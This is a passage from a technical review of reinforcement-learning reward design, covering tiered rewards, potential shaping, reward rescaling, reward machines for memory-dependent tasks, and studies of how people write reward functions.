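In the simplest version, every state is a goal, an obstacle or background, and entering a goal or an obstacle ends the episode. Let G(t) be the probability that a policy has reached a goal by step t, and O(t) the probability that it has hit an obstacle by then. Policy A *dominates* policy B if

G_A(t) ≥ G_B(t) and O_A(t) ≤ O_B(t) for every t,

with a strict difference at some t. Policies that no other policy dominates are *Pareto-optimal*. Zhou and colleagues count these as acceptable and all others as unacceptable.

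This rule doesn't require the designer to list any policies, but it leaves many pairs unranked. In one of the paper's examples, a policy raises the chance of reaching the goal by 5% and the chance of hitting an obstacle by 8%, so neither it nor the original policy dominates the other.

The acceptable set can therefore include policies with very different levels of risk. In the textbook grid with the goal and the fire (lava, in this paper), there is always a Pareto-optimal policy that never enters the fire. There is also always one with the best possible chance of reaching the goal in the minimum five steps, although it has to pass the fire on some runs and can slip into it.

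### A condition on three rewards

Most designers would give the fire the lowest reward, the goal the highest, and ordinary cells something in between. Zhou and colleagues drew 1,000 random reward functions with this order for the textbook grid. For 90.5% of them, another policy dominated the optimal policy.

They prove that a stricter condition is enough in any environment of this kind:

r_obstacle < r_background / (1 − γ) < r_goal.

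The middle term, W, is the reward an agent collects by wandering among background states forever. Reaching a goal must yield more than W, and hitting an obstacle must yield less.

A short calculation shows why this works. An agent that enters the goal at step T gives up the rest of its wandering, worth γᵀW at the start, and receives γᵀ · r_goal instead. The same holds for obstacles, so the start-state value of a policy is

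V = W + (r_goal − W) · g + (r_obstacle − W) · o,

where g is the average of γᵀ over all episodes, counting an episode as zero if it never reaches a goal, and o is the same average for obstacles. A policy that is at least as likely to have reached the goal by every step has at least as high a g, because g = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗG(t). Under the condition, the first bracket is positive and the second negative. A policy that dominates another therefore always has a higher value, and the optimal policy can't be dominated.

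The paper's theorem covers only the optimal policy, but this calculation shows that the reward function puts every ranked pair in the right order. It therefore expresses the whole policy ordering in Abel and colleagues' sense, without using any transition probabilities.

The formula also explains the failures. With a discount factor of 0.9, a background reward of 0.5 and a goal reward of 1, wandering is worth 5, so the agent avoids the goal. If the background reward is −0.5 and the fire reward is −1, wandering is worth −5, so the agent loses less by ending the episode in the fire.

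If three values are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 and sorted, about 7.8% of the draws meet the condition at this discount factor, which is close to the 9.5% of random rewards that worked in the paper. If the paper sampled its rewards in a similar way, few rewards that fail the condition work in this grid.

The paper gives three example reward functions for the grid, R, G and B, all in the intuitive order. At a discount factor of 0.9, G meets the condition and its optimal policy is Pareto-optimal. B violates the condition, and its optimal policy is dominated because the agent has little incentive to reach the goal and is also poor at avoiding the fire. R also fails the condition, because it reaches only equality where a strict inequality is required, but its optimal policy is still Pareto-optimal. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary.

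Equality can be harmless, as when the fire's reward equals W. The last term of the formula is then zero, and only early arrival at the goal counts. The agent still has an incentive to avoid the fire, because an episode that ends there never reaches the goal.

The condition depends on the discount factor. The grid's original rewards of −0.04 per step, +1 at the goal and −1 in the fire satisfy it at 0.9, where W is −0.4, but not at 0.96 or above, where W is −1 or lower. The "regular reward" from Abel and colleagues' grid experiment, which gives 0 per step, satisfies it at every discount factor.

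If the timing of arrivals stays the same, the agent decides the 5%-against-8% trade differently under these two rewards. Under the regular reward, the brackets are 1 and −1, so the agent rejects the trade. Under the original rewards at 0.9, they are 1.4 and −0.6, so the gain of 0.07 outweighs the loss of 0.048 and the agent accepts. Both reward functions express the same ranking, so a designer who cares how much risk the agent takes still has to choose the numbers carefully.

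### More than three tiers

Extra tiers can represent subgoals. For k tiers, Zhou and colleagues require

r₁ < r₂ / (1 − γ) < r₃ / (1 − γ)² < … < r_k / (1 − γ)ᵏ⁻¹ ≤ 0.

In their experiments, they set the top tier to 0 and each lower tier to r_i = r_{i+1} / (1 − γ) − δ, where γ is the discount factor and δ is a small constant. With γ = 0.9, δ = 0.1 and six tiers, the rewards are 0, −0.1, −1.1, −11.1, −111.1 and −1,111.1. Raising γ to 0.95 lowers the bottom tier to −16,842.1.

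One step in any tier below the top now carries a larger penalty than staying forever in the next tier up. The paper describes the resulting behaviour as ratchet-like: the agent climbs to higher tiers as fast as it can and avoids falling back.

A ratchet is a problem when the agent must pass through a lower-reward state to reach the goal. Suppose the agent is in a cell with a reward of −0.1, where it can stay by walking into a wall, and the only route to the goal crosses one cell with a reward of −1.1. At a discount factor of 0.9, staying forever is worth −1, while crossing is worth −0.1 − 0.9 × 1.1 = −1.09. The optimal policy is therefore to stay and never reach the goal, even though crossing is safe.

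This example contradicts the paper's theorem for k tiers as stated. According to the theorem, no policy can avoid the worst tier as well as the optimal policy does and also be at least as likely as that policy, by every step, to have visited each of the other tiers. The policy that crosses does both, and it also reaches the goal. The guarantee for three tiers is sound, but with more tiers a designer has to make sure the agent can get from each tier to the goal without moving to a lower tier.

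### Q-learning in the flag grid

The first learning experiment satisfies this requirement. In the flag grid, the agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to collect four flags in a fixed order before going to the goal. It moves in the chosen direction 80% of the time and at random otherwise. The state includes the flags collected so far. States with the same number of flags form one tier, so there are five tiers for zero to four flags, and the goal is the sixth. The agent can't lose a flag, so it never falls back to an earlier tier.

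Zhou and colleagues compared three rewards, averaging over 30 runs:

- the tiered reward;
- a step penalty of −1, with +1 at the goal;
- a shaped reward, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the step penalty and uses the tier values as the potential Φ.

The step penalty contains no information about flags, so comparing it with the tiered reward can't separate the effect of that information from the effect of how the reward presents it. The shaped reward is a better comparison because its potential contains the same information as the tiers.

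Among agents whose tables started at zero, those with the tiered reward learned fastest. The shaped reward did worst, orders of magnitude behind the plain step penalty.

The reason is that the potential is negative in every tier below the top, so an agent that stays in a tier gains (1 − γ) times the size of that tier's penalty. With the values above, an agent that wanders without a flag receives 111.1 − 1 = 110.1 for every step. The actions it tries first therefore look better than untried ones, whose entries are still zero, and it tends to repeat them. Picking up the first flag gives a reward of about 1,010, but the agent has to come across the flag to get it.

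*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains this another way. A Q-learning agent with a shaped reward behaves exactly like one without shaping whose table entries start higher by Φ. Here, the entries for states without a flag would start at −1,111.1, which is far too low because no true value under the step penalty is below −10.

Zhou and colleagues also tried a remedy suggested by this equivalence. They started all tables at 100,000, which for the shaped reward is like starting at about 98,889 without shaping, so the table is optimistic again and the agent explores systematically. Agents with the shaped reward did much better, though those with the tiered reward still learned faster. The paper reports similar results for discount factors from 0.85 to 0.99 and initial values from 1,000 to 10¹⁰.

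One can also repair the potential itself by adding a suitable constant to its value in every non-terminal state. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows that the first attempt at an action raises its table entry only if the shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ) times the initial value. With the right constant, only steps towards higher potential meet this condition. In the paper's grid world, which gave a reward only at the goal, agents learned the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only when the constant matched the table's initial values.

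The remedy has a drawback. When every step carried a penalty, the matching constant made the end of an episode very attractive to the agent, even if the episode had only run out of time. Some runs learned very quickly, but others got stuck returning to the place where an earlier episode had been cut off.

The shaped reward was thus a weak competitor when it started from a table of zeros, a flaw that can be corrected. The comparison with high initial values is fairer, so the tiered reward's lead there is better evidence for it. Zhou and colleagues say they aren't arguing against shaping, but they present not having to tune the initial values as an advantage of tiers.

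They also varied the number of tiers in four other grid worlds, with 300 runs each: a chain of 90 states, an open grid of 81 cells, a frozen lake with holes, and a grid with walls and lava. More tiers made learning faster. The tiered reward always beat the step penalty and was at least as good as the shaped reward. R-max, which learns a model of the environment, gave similar results.

The experiments in these four worlds measured how many steps the agent took to reach the goal for the first time. This shows how well a reward directs exploration, but an agent could reach the goal quickly and still settle on a policy that stops short of it, as in the example with the wall.

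### Image-based tasks and neural networks

The remaining experiments use MiniGrid, a collection of small grid tasks in which the agent sees an image. The learning algorithm is PPO, which keeps each change to a neural network's policy small. In EmptyGrid the agent crosses an open room, in FourRooms it must find the gaps between rooms, and in DoorKey it must fetch a key and unlock a door. Zhou and colleagues used three tiers in each task. They based the tiers on the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal in EmptyGrid and FourRooms, and on completed subgoals in DoorKey.

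They trained agents on the tiered reward, the step penalty or the shaped reward, with 30 runs each, and scored them all on MiniGrid's original reward. An agent that reaches the goal scores 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed), and one that fails scores 0.

Agents with the tiered reward learned fastest overall in all three tasks. In FourRooms, agents with the shaped reward were ahead at first, and results varied widely between runs for every reward.

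Zhou and colleagues again blame the positive rewards for staying in a tier, which encourage an agent to exploit what it knows. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) supports this explanation for networks that estimate action values. Subtracting a constant from all rewards led to more exploration, and adding a constant led to more cautious exploitation. PPO chooses actions from a learned policy instead of comparing value estimates, so it is less clear that the same mechanism applies.

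### What rescaling does to the tiers

Rewards in the thousands make neural networks hard to train, so Zhou and colleagues scaled the tiered rewards linearly to lie between −1 and 0. This preserves the ranking of policies, because it multiplies every reward by the same positive number. But the tiers grow exponentially, so scaling leaves most of them just below 0.

The table shows the penalty in the second-best tier when the worst tier is at −1, calculated from the tier formula. An agent can distinguish the second-best tier from the goal only by detecting this penalty.

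| Discount factor | 3 tiers | 5 tiers | 7 tiers | 9 tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.067 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 9 × 10⁻⁴ | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁴ |

In a comparison of three, five, seven and nine tiers, more tiers made learning faster and steadier in EmptyGrid. In DoorKey, seven and nine tiers were both much better than three or five. In FourRooms, five tiers were best, and each further increase slowed learning.

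Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to rescaling. They report that rewards above the third tier shrank to between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁵, too small to tell apart at some levels of numerical precision. That range fits a discount factor of about 0.99, but it is hard to reconcile with a footnote that gives the discount factor in these experiments as 0.5, chosen to limit the problem. At 0.5, even nine tiers leave a penalty of 0.004.

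Rescaling alone also doesn't explain why EmptyGrid improved. The walls in FourRooms may partly explain the difference. An agent there often has to move away from the goal to reach a gap, and the more tiers the designer divides the distance into, the more often this detour takes the agent down a tier. The reward then favours staying put, as in the example with the wall. Basing the tiers on walking distance through the gaps would remove this problem without changing the rescaling, so it could separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't test this.

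Other experiments show that rescaling can damage learning. Dann and Thangarajah (2021), in *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning*, built a video game that starts as Pong and switches to Atlantis once the player has scored ten points. Rewards in Atlantis are about 1,000 times larger. An agent using Pop-Art, a method that continually rescales its learning targets to a standard size, made no meaningful progress beyond the Pong phase. The first large rewards probably caused Pop-Art to shrink the signals from Pong, which the agent still needed to reach Atlantis. In a version of Pong where each point doubles the next reward, Pop-Art and another standard method for large rewards both essentially failed.

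Clipping large rewards causes a different problem. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), an agent that played Ms. Pac-Man with rewards clipped to between −1 and 1 valued ghosts no more than pellets. With unclipped rewards and Pop-Art, it learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher.

A similar loss occurs when language models are trained. GRPO, a common algorithm, samples several answers to each question, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, consider two answers scored on two yes-or-no criteria. If one answer meets neither criterion and the other meets one, the normalised scores are −0.71 and 0.71. If the other answer meets both, the scores are the same, so the extra success adds nothing to the signal. Normalising the scores for each criterion separately before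 adding them gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case. Models trained this way did better than models trained with GRPO in tests on tool use, mathematics and coding.

In all these cases, the learning algorithm works with a transformed version of the designer's reward function. The transformation can lose distinctions the task depends on, even if the original function expresses the task perfectly.

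### Whether the trained agents satisfy the ranking

The three-tier theorem is about optimal policies, but the experiments measure how quickly agents learn. None of the reported results show whether a trained agent's policy is Pareto-optimal.

MiniGrid's original reward comes closest to testing the ranking, because it is higher when the agent reaches the goal sooner. But EmptyGrid, FourRooms and DoorKey have no hazard like the fire, so they test only half of the ranking. The frozen lake and the lava grid do have hazards, but the results there report only the time until the agent first reaches the goal, not how often it fell into a hole or the lava on the way.

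In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) did measure such failures. They looked for the smallest penalty that makes an optimal agent minimise its chance of ever entering an unsafe state, whatever the other rewards are. In their simplest example, the goal is two steps away, the unsafe state is one step away, and each step gives a reward of −1. If the penalty for the unsafe state is less than 2, the agent ends the episode there instead of going to the goal. In general, the penalty they derive is larger when the agent can take longer to finish, and smaller when its actions have more influence on where it ends up.

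They then trained Q-learning agents in a grid with lava for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 70 runs. The agents received −0.1 per step and +1 at the goal. Small lava penalties led to policies that often ended in the lava, and large ones slowed learning. When the agents estimated the penalty themselves, their estimates grew as the grid became more slippery.

The three-tier condition does not adjust for how slippery the grid is. With a reward of −0.1 per step and a discount factor of 0.9, any lava reward below −1 satisfies it. The optimal policy is then Pareto-optimal, but it may still enter the lava more often than necessary in exchange for reaching the goal sooner.

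For small grids, testing the ranking directly would take little computation. After training, one can calculate G(t) and O(t) exactly for the agent's greedy policy and search for a policy that dominates it. This would show whether agents that stop short of the optimum, as most do, still end up with acceptable policies. Zhou and colleagues have published their code, so the trained agents are easy to reproduce.

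## Tasks that need memory: experiments with reward machines

The agents in the experiments described so far learned tasks that a Markov reward function can express. Abel and colleagues proved that no such function exists for some other tasks, such as always moving in the same direction. But a designer can also change what the state contains.

### Recording the first move

Suppose the state in a grid of nine cells records the agent's first move of the episode as well as its position. The nine cells then become 45 states, because the record can be empty, up, down, left or right. The designer can now list the allowed actions in each state, with any action allowed if the record is empty and only the recorded one otherwise. A reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for all others expresses this task, provided the designer also accepts policies that differ only in states the agent never reaches.

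The new task is slightly weaker than the original because, if the start cell is random, the agent may go up from one start cell and left from another, as long as it keeps its direction within each episode. Requiring the same direction from every start cell would bring back the old problem, because the first moves in different cells would have to match.

The two-state task of using each action in exactly one state shows why the agent itself needs access to the memory. Suppose the reward is 1 in Right whenever the agent's action differs from the one it just took in Left, and 0 otherwise. At a discount factor of 0.9, AB and BA are both worth 4.74, and AA and BB are worth 0, so this history-dependent reward ranks the four policies correctly.

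A Q-learning agent that sees only Left and Right will still struggle. Both actions in Left earn nothing and lead to Right, so their table entries move towards the same number, 0.9 times the best entry in Right, and the agent has no reason to stick with either action. Whenever its preference in Left changes, its preference in Right is wrong until it relearns the entries there. If the agent instead distinguishes "Right after A" from "Right after B", it can learn the correct reply to each, and the tie in Left no longer matters.

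### How a reward machine works

A *reward machine* adds this kind of memory systematically. It has a finite number of states of its own, changes state when certain events occur, and gives a reward that depends on the change. A detector called a labelling function reports these events.

In a standard example, the agent must fetch coffee and then go to the office. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) describe a version on a 12-by-9 grid in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*. The reward machine starts in the state "no coffee" and switches to "has coffee" when the agent reaches the coffee machine. When the agent then reaches the office, the reward machine switches to "done" and gives a reward of 1. The agent gets no reward for reaching the office without coffee.

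In their example, the agent starts one cell to the right of the coffee machine and two cells above the office. The shortest route is left, right, down, down, which passes through the start cell twice and requires a different action each time. The table gives the value of each action in that cell, calculated for a discount factor of 0.9:

| Machine state | Left | Down |
|---|---|---|
| No coffee | 0.729 | 0.590 |
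| Has coffee | 0.729 | 0.900 |

An agent that sees only its position has a single row for this cell. If it always goes left, it can't take the shortest route to the office after getting the coffee. If it always goes down, it leaves without coffee. It can succeed only by moving randomly or by taking a detour that never requires two different actions in the same cell.

To solve this problem, Q-learning can run over pairs of environment state and machine state, with the same update rule. The table for the office task grows from 108 rows to 216, one for each cell with and without coffee. The reward is Markov again because the pair contains everything it depends on. Krug and Neider (2026) prove this for their version of the machine in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*. Q-learning over the pairs therefore converges to an optimal policy under its usual conditions.

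If the agent knows the machine's rules, it can learn faster with a variant called QRM, which updates the table for every machine state after each step. Suppose the agent walks into the office without coffee. It earns nothing, but it can tell from the rules that the same step would have earned 1 with coffee, so it can update that entry too. It can therefore learn the second half of the task before completing the first. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* that these updates are equivalent to ordinary Q-learning updates over the pairs.

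Researchers studied history-dependent rewards as early as 1996, and Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte and Klassen, 2020), a longer account, tested several ways of using the machine's structure, including QRM-style updates, automatic reward shaping and splitting the task into parts. In grid-like and continuous environments, agents that used the structure needed less experience and learned better policies.

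### Agents with and without memory

Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, directly tested whether an agent needs to see the memory. Their environment is a grid with letters on some cells. The agent must visit A, which displays a number N, then B, then C, and then D N times. Visiting a letter out of order fails the task. A program called a monitor tracks progress, much as a reward machine does. For this test N was 1, and the agents trained by Q-learning for 1,000 episodes:

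| Agent | Sees the monitor's state | Reward for each completed stage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Yes | Yes | Learned to succeed every time |
| Reduced version | Yes | No | Learned to succeed every time, slightly sooner |
| RMLGym, an earlier system | No | No | Did not learn the task reliably |

The full method has two advantages over RMLGym, memory and extra rewards, so its success alone wouldn't show which one mattered. The reduced version has only the memory and does just as well. Without memory, the same move onto C can lead to success or failure, depending on events the agent can't see.

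Krug and Neider also included a control without memory. In an office grid of 15 by 11 cells, the agent had to visit one inner office, then another, and then return to its starting position, for rewards of 1, 2 and 10 respectively. In a second task, it had to visit three corners in a fixed order. They paused training every 5,000 steps and ran the greedy policy 20 times. They averaged the last ten evaluations and scaled the result so that 1 is the best possible score. On the first task, an agent that always stops after the second office would score 3/13, or about 0.23.

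Q-learning over positions alone scored poorly on both tasks. Q-learning over pairs reached a score of 1 on both, with either an ordinary reward machine or the paper's version, which reads events directly from the agent's coordinates and needs no separate detector.

Krug and Neider also tested a different kind of memory in continuous environments, including a modified Mountain Car task in which a car must climb the right-hand hill, return to the middle and almost stop, and then climb the left-hand hill. One neural network received the last 100 states as input. They expected this to cover all the necessary steps, but the network still did poorly. Networks that received the current state and the reward machine's state did well, though not optimally. A long record of past states may contain the necessary information, but the network still has to learn which parts matter.

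These tasks differ from those in the impossibility theorem because they require memory. The shortest coffee route requires the agent to act differently on two visits to the same cell, so no policy based on position alone can follow it. In the two-state task, an agent without memory can follow either good policy, and the only difficulty is expressing that both are acceptable.

The experiments therefore show that agents can learn tasks with history-dependent rewards once they can observe the relevant memory. None of them includes the two-state task or the task of always moving in the same direction, so the support for the remedy in those cases comes from the constructions above and the convergence theorem. Both experiments would be easy to run.

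### When the detectors make mistakes

A reward machine depends on the accuracy of its detector. If the detector misses the coffee, the machine stays in the "no coffee" state, and the agent's memory is wrong for the rest of the episode. Parac and colleagues studied this with detectors that were 100%, 90% or 80% reliable.

Their agent keeps a probability for each machine state instead of committing to one. If the detector gives a 65% chance that the agent has reached the coffee machine, the agent assigns about 65% to "has coffee" and 35% to "no coffee". A neural network trained with PPO takes these probabilities and the agent's observation as input. The agent also learns the machine itself. A logic-programming system searches for a simple machine that fits most of the recorded episodes, and may ignore some that seem to contain detector errors.

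The tasks came from two environments. In the office grid, the agent had to fetch coffee, fetch coffee and mail in either order, or visit four locations in sequence. The results for each of these tasks came from five sets of ten random maps. In WaterWorld, the agent was a ball that had to touch moving balls of certain colours, and each experiment used five random starting arrangements. In most tasks, only the detector for the first required event was unreliable.

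The comparison included a method that learns a machine but trusts every report, and a recurrent network, which has to develop its own memory during training:

| Task | Learned machine with probabilities | Learned machine that trusts every report | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Solved at all three levels | Much worse with noise | Never solved consistently |
| Coffee and mail | Solved at all three levels | Much worse with noise | Failed |
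| Four locations | Solved at 100% and 90%, worse at 80% | Failed with noise | Failed |
| Red, green, blue | Solved at all three levels | Much worse with noise | Much slower |
| Green after red, blue at any time | Solved at all three levels | Much worse with noise | Slower, but solved |
| Red, green, blue, cyan | Solved at all three levels | Failed even without noise | No progress |

In the last task, the method that trusts every report failed because its solver ran out of time, so we can learn little about noise from that result. The comparison with the recurrent network also isn't entirely fair, because the agents with reward machines received extra shaping rewards for progress. When Parac and colleagues removed these rewards in the coffee task, their agent learned more slowly but reached similar final performance. The extra rewards therefore don't explain the recurrent network's failure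 in that task, although they may have contributed in the harder ones.

A handwritten machine, used with the same probabilities, served as an upper bound. The learned machines usually came close to it but took longer to train. They did better in one test, the coffee task with all three relevant detectors noisy. At every step, the handwritten machine assigned a small probability to the agent having both fetched the coffee and reached the office. These probabilities added up and could end the episode too early, but they accumulated more slowly in the learned machine. A machine that describes the task exactly can therefore be worse for training than one that allows for detector errors.

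The probabilities can also make the agent overconfident. If it stays beside the coffee machine for two more steps, its confidence that it has coffee rises from 65% to 96%, although it has learned nothing new. This happens because the update treats each report as independent evidence, even when all of them come from the same cell. Parac and colleagues saw little practical effect from this in their experiments.

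When every detector was right 80% of the time, agents did well on sequences of up to three locations, started to struggle at four, and did much worse at five. A detector with that accuracy gets five events in a row right only 33% of the time, so few successful episodes have few enough detection errors to learn a machine from. In another test, the detectors were simple classifiers trained on recorded episodes, and neither the handwritten nor the learned machine led to optimal behaviour in the coffee task.

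Corazza and colleagues study noisy rewards instead of noisy detectors, for instance when an agent sells ore at a fluctuating price. If the agent already has the machine, this noise does not change which policy is optimal, because only the average rewards matter. But if the agent has to learn the machine, a method that expects exact rewards either finds no machine that fits or builds a huge one that reproduces the noise. Their method, which allows for a known amount of noise, did substantially better in two case studies.

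### What the extra memory costs

Each additional machine state adds another copy of the environment to the agent's table. An algorithm that treats each pair of environment state and machine state as a new state has to learn the effects of the agent's actions again for every machine state, even though having coffee, for example, doesn't change how the agent moves. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi, 2025) shows how much extra learning this can require and how to avoid some of it.

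The QR-Max algorithm learns how each action moves the agent once, then uses that knowledge in every machine state. It treats an action's effects in a cell as known after 39 trials. With 108 cells, four actions and a machine with four states, learning each action separately for every combination of cell and machine state takes 108 × 4 × 4 × 39 = 67,392 trials. Sharing reduces this to 16,848, plus 432 observations of how the machine changes state.

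They compared algorithms in three grids where actions sometimes go wrong. Training stopped when a statistical test on 10,000 episodes per policy could no longer distinguish the learned policy from a computed optimal one. The table gives the average number of steps over ten runs:

| Algorithm | 10 × 10 grid | 12 × 9 office | 15 × 15 maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRM (knows the machine's rules) | 162,040 | 225,140 | 9,910,340 |
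| R-Max over pairs | 49,759 | 272,080 | 82,000 |
| QR-Max | 14,483 | 24,222 | 20,150 |
| QR-Max with the machine's rules | 4,150 | 3,125 | 5,630 |

Trapasso and colleagues describe their approach as 10 to 100 times more efficient than R-Max. This holds for the version that is given the reward machine's rules. Without those rules, QR-Max needs between an eleventh and a third as many steps as R-Max.

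The maze has two coffee machines. Delivering coffee from the nearer one earns a reward of 1, and delivering better coffee from the farther one earns 1,000. QRM took almost ten million steps, about 500 times as many as QR-Max, because for a long time it kept going to the nearer machine. This happened even though the reward machine expressed the task correctly and QRM is guaranteed to converge eventually.

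Some tasks, such as visiting A any number of times and then B equally often, need more memory than any finite machine has. A reward machine can handle this task up to a fixed limit, but it needs more states as the limit rises. The monitor that Donnelly and colleagues use can store numbers, so a short description covers every case. In the letter task with N up to 10, their agents succeeded for every value of N, while agents with a competing kind of machine failed above 3. But Donnelly and colleagues had built the competing machines only for values up to 3, so the result shows how convenient the description is, not how well the agents learn. A short description also doesn't shrink the agent's table, which still needs separate entries for each remaining number of visits to D.

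Someone also has to write the machine, unless the agent infers it. In Krug and Neider's method, the agent starts with a machine that has only one state. When an observed reward contradicts the machine, a solver finds the smallest machine that fits all the contradictory episodes so far. In the discrete office grid, the agent learned optimal policies and machines equivalent to the true one. In the continuous version, the inferred boundaries of an office were off by up to about 0.002 of a cell width, and the policies were good but not optimal.

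Inference can take a lot of computing time. In the experiments by Parac and colleagues, it took less than 0.01% of training time for the coffee task, but an average of 27% and up to 75% for visiting four locations with detectors at 80%. Inference can also miss part of the task. If the agent can reach the office only by passing the coffee machine, the simplest reward machine that fits its experience leaves out the coffee.

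A designer must still specify the task when the agent learns the reward machine. The agent infers the machine from history-dependent rewards, so someone must already have built a system that gives those rewards.

### Several reward signals and other ways to specify a task

Miura leaves the state unchanged and replaces the single reward with several signals, each with its own threshold. For a consistent set of deterministic policies, this never requires more signals than there are bad policies, because a flat surface can always separate one bad policy from all the good ones. In the task of always moving in the same direction on a nine-cell grid with a random start, this limit is 262,140, though one signal can often exclude many policies at once. The guarantee doesn't cover policies that act at random. In the two-state task, an agent that flips a fair coin at every step has a discounted count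 of B actions that averages 5, so it passes Miura's thresholds even though it often repeats an action. Miura provides no algorithm for finding the signals and trains no agents.

Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways of specifying a task, also without training agents. They count one method as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. Reward machines and linear temporal logic, which describes tasks with statements such as "eventually reach the office" or "never enter the fire", can each express some tasks that the other cannot. The same holds between each of these two and several other methods, including one that judges policies by their long-run average reward. A few very general methods can express everything the others can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that no practical algorithm can optimise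 them in general. The comparison covers only policies that choose actions from the environment's current state. It therefore doesn't measure what reward machines can do for agents that also see the machine's state, as the successful agents in the experiments did.

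## Rewards written by people and by language models

Outside small grids, people design a reward by writing a formula, training an agent on it, watching what the agent does and editing the formula. They don't list the good policies and solve a linear program. In recent systems, a language model writes the formula. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) asked researchers how they had arrived at their rewards for self-driving cars, and all eight teams that described their process had used trial and error.

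Checking a reward written this way requires a definition of the task that doesn't depend on the reward. The experiments below differ mainly in which definition they use.

### Thirty people and four numbers

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, used a task small enough for a computer to solve exactly. In the Hungry Thirsty grid, food lies in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. On each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the agent scores one point for each step on which it isn't hungry.

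The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. One suitable reward gives 1 when the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise, which reproduces the score. All the available learning algorithms could learn from it. The open question was whether people would write a reward that works.

The 30 participants came from four US research universities. Most were PhD students, and all had used reinforcement learning in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. They had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, with a bonus for the ten best agents. The reward had to work wherever the food and water were.

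Booth and colleagues checked each reward with value iteration, which computes a near-optimal policy from full knowledge of the environment. They computed one policy from the participant's reward and discount factor and another from the simple reward above, then compared the two policies' average scores over 100 episodes. If the scores matched, they counted the participant's reward as valid for that layout.

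| Positions of food and water | 6 × 6 grid (12 people) | 4 × 4 grid (18 people) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent corners | 10 valid | 15 valid | 83% |
| Opposite corners | 4 valid | 10 valid | 47% |

Fifty-three percent of the participants submitted a reward that failed to express the task. A weak learning algorithm can't explain these failures, since value iteration involves no trial-and-error learning. But the test evaluates the reward and discount factor together, so a poor choice of discount factor could be the cause.

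The most common mistake was to rate how good each situation is at that moment. One participant gave −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. The best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the ratings look reasonable.

A rough calculation for the 4 × 4 grid shows why. An agent that stays at the water averages at least 0.17 per step, even if it turns thirsty on one step in ten. If the food is nine steps away, an agent that sets out for it has a 39% chance of arriving before it gets thirsty, and it then loses 1 per step on the way back. An agent that goes back and forth between water and food averages about −0.1 per step.

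Eighty-three percent of participants reasoned about the goodness of states in this way at some point, but only 30% remarked on how rewards add up over time. Ninety-seven percent added rewards or penalties to the simple version, although the task didn't require it.

### Rewards fitted to one learner

Booth and colleagues also tested whether a reward that works well with one learning algorithm works well with another. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each of 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by the agents' scores during training. They then changed one setting and ranked the functions again. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau-b, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and near 0 for unrelated ones.

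The correlation was 0.11 when the learning rate was changed from 0.25 to 0.05, and between 0.04 and 0.12 when the discount factor was changed. A further test used 107 rewards written by participants to compare Q-learning with three algorithms that use neural networks (PPO, A2C and DDQN). The correlations between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

These numbers probably overstate the problem somewhat. A different discount factor can change which policy is optimal, so some rewards may express the task at one value but not at another. Noise in the ten runs per reward would also lower the correlation, even between two repetitions of the same setting.

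One reward function shows the effect of chance. In ten runs, it led to a total score of 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. Booth and colleagues had picked it because this gap was so extreme. In 30 new runs, the gap was smaller but still large, with averages of about 139,000 for DDQN and 15,000 for A2C.

The participants' own rewards showed a similar pattern. Of the 22 people who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did clearly better with at least one of DDQN, PPO and A2C. "Clearly better" meant a margin of 20,000 points over 5,000 episodes, which is four more steps without hunger per episode. This definition of overfitting is lenient, because the submitted reward could still be better with the other two algorithms. But some cases were severe. With one participant's discarded reward, a DDQN agent spent about 28 steps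 per episode without hunger, compared with 0.2 with the submitted reward.

Booth and colleagues point out that learning speed may depend on the combination of reward and algorithm. Most of the advice from Sowerby and colleagues on designing rewards for fast learning is based on Q-learning with fixed settings, so it may not apply to other algorithms or settings.

The best reward can change while an agent is learning. In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) copied a partly trained agent, continued training each copy on a different candidate reward, and compared the results. Early in training, the comparisons were unreliable or favoured a reward that gave frequent guidance, but later they favoured a reward closer to the real task. On a simulated robot-arm task, agents that started with the guiding reward and then switched reached a final success rate of 0.16, compared with 0.02 for agents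 trained only on the task reward. Results varied widely between the eight runs, and the best schedule depended on the set of candidate rewards.

### Comparing a reward's ranking with a person's

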